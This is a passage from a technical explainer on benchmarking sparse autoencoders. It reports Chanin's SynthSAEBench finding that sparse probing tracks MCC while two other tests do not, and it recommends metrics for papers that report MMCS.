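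Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on SynthSAEBench, with five designs and seven sparsity levels, and built an artificial version of each test. If a test is valid, autoencoders with better MCC or F1 should generally score higher on it. Chanin measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two scores rank the autoencoders in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

Sparse probing did best, with a correlation with MCC of 0.87 when the concepts combined features the dictionary was expected to contain and the classifier could use 16 latents. The correlation was 0.49 for single features, partly because the test was too easy. The classifier's accuracy was above 0.99 for almost every autoencoder, while the autoencoders' MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

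The other two tests were unreliable. At the usual setting, which removes ten latents, targeted probe perturbation had a correlation of −0.03 with MCC. Spurious correlation removal had a correlation of 0.65, but it also ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones. That dictionary contained the 4,096 most common features exactly and had the correct activities, so its MCC and F1 were both 1. When the test removed 500 latents, its correlation with MCC fell to −0.64. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using either test.

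The failure with the perfect dictionary is the strongest evidence because it doesn't depend on whether MCC or F1 is the better standard, as some of the correlations do. With 500 latents removed, targeted probe perturbation correlated at +0.60 with MCC but −0.49 with F1. Chanin counts a test as successful if it correlates with either score, reasoning that the two measure different aspects of quality. That is reasonable, but it makes it easier for a test to succeed, and a test that correlates with one score can still favour autoencoders that do badly on the other.

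All 35 autoencoders had the same width, so MCC's denominator, which changes with width, didn't distort their ranking. A comparison that included dictionaries with more latents than true features would need another score to detect spurious latents.

Like MMCS, MCC and sparse probing can't detect when latents are paired with the wrong decoder directions. Shuffling a trained autoencoder's decoder vectors gives each latent another latent's direction but leaves its activity unchanged, so the reconstructions become wrong. MMCS and MCC don't change because the set of directions is the same, and sparse probing doesn't change because it uses only the activities. Chanin confirmed this for sparse probing on an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, where accuracy stayed at 0.86 after shuffling. F1 as SynthSAEBench defines it would fall sharply, because it uses a latent's direction to choose a feature and the latent's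 activity to test the match.

### What to report

A paper that reports MMCS can make it much easier to interpret with a few more numbers, most of which come from the same table of cosines:

- The dimension, the number of features, the width and the chance baseline. Without these, a score that random directions could achieve may look like partial recovery.
- The latent-averaged score, which falls when a dictionary contains many spurious latents, as in B.
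- Uniqueness, together with its maximum of G/J and its value for random directions. A low value for the width points to copies, as in C.
- The share of features above a stated cut-off, or preferably a histogram of every feature's best cosine. This separates a dictionary that misses some features entirely from one that matches all of them poorly.
- MCC, with the number of latents and features left unpaired. If the dictionary is at least as wide as the truth, an MCC well below the absolute MMCS means that several features share a best match, as they do when latents merge.
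- The number of dead latents, since a dead latent can be a feature's best match without ever helping to reconstruct it.
- Precision and recall as well as F1. These expose latents that miss the right inputs or respond to the wrong ones, even if every direction is correct.
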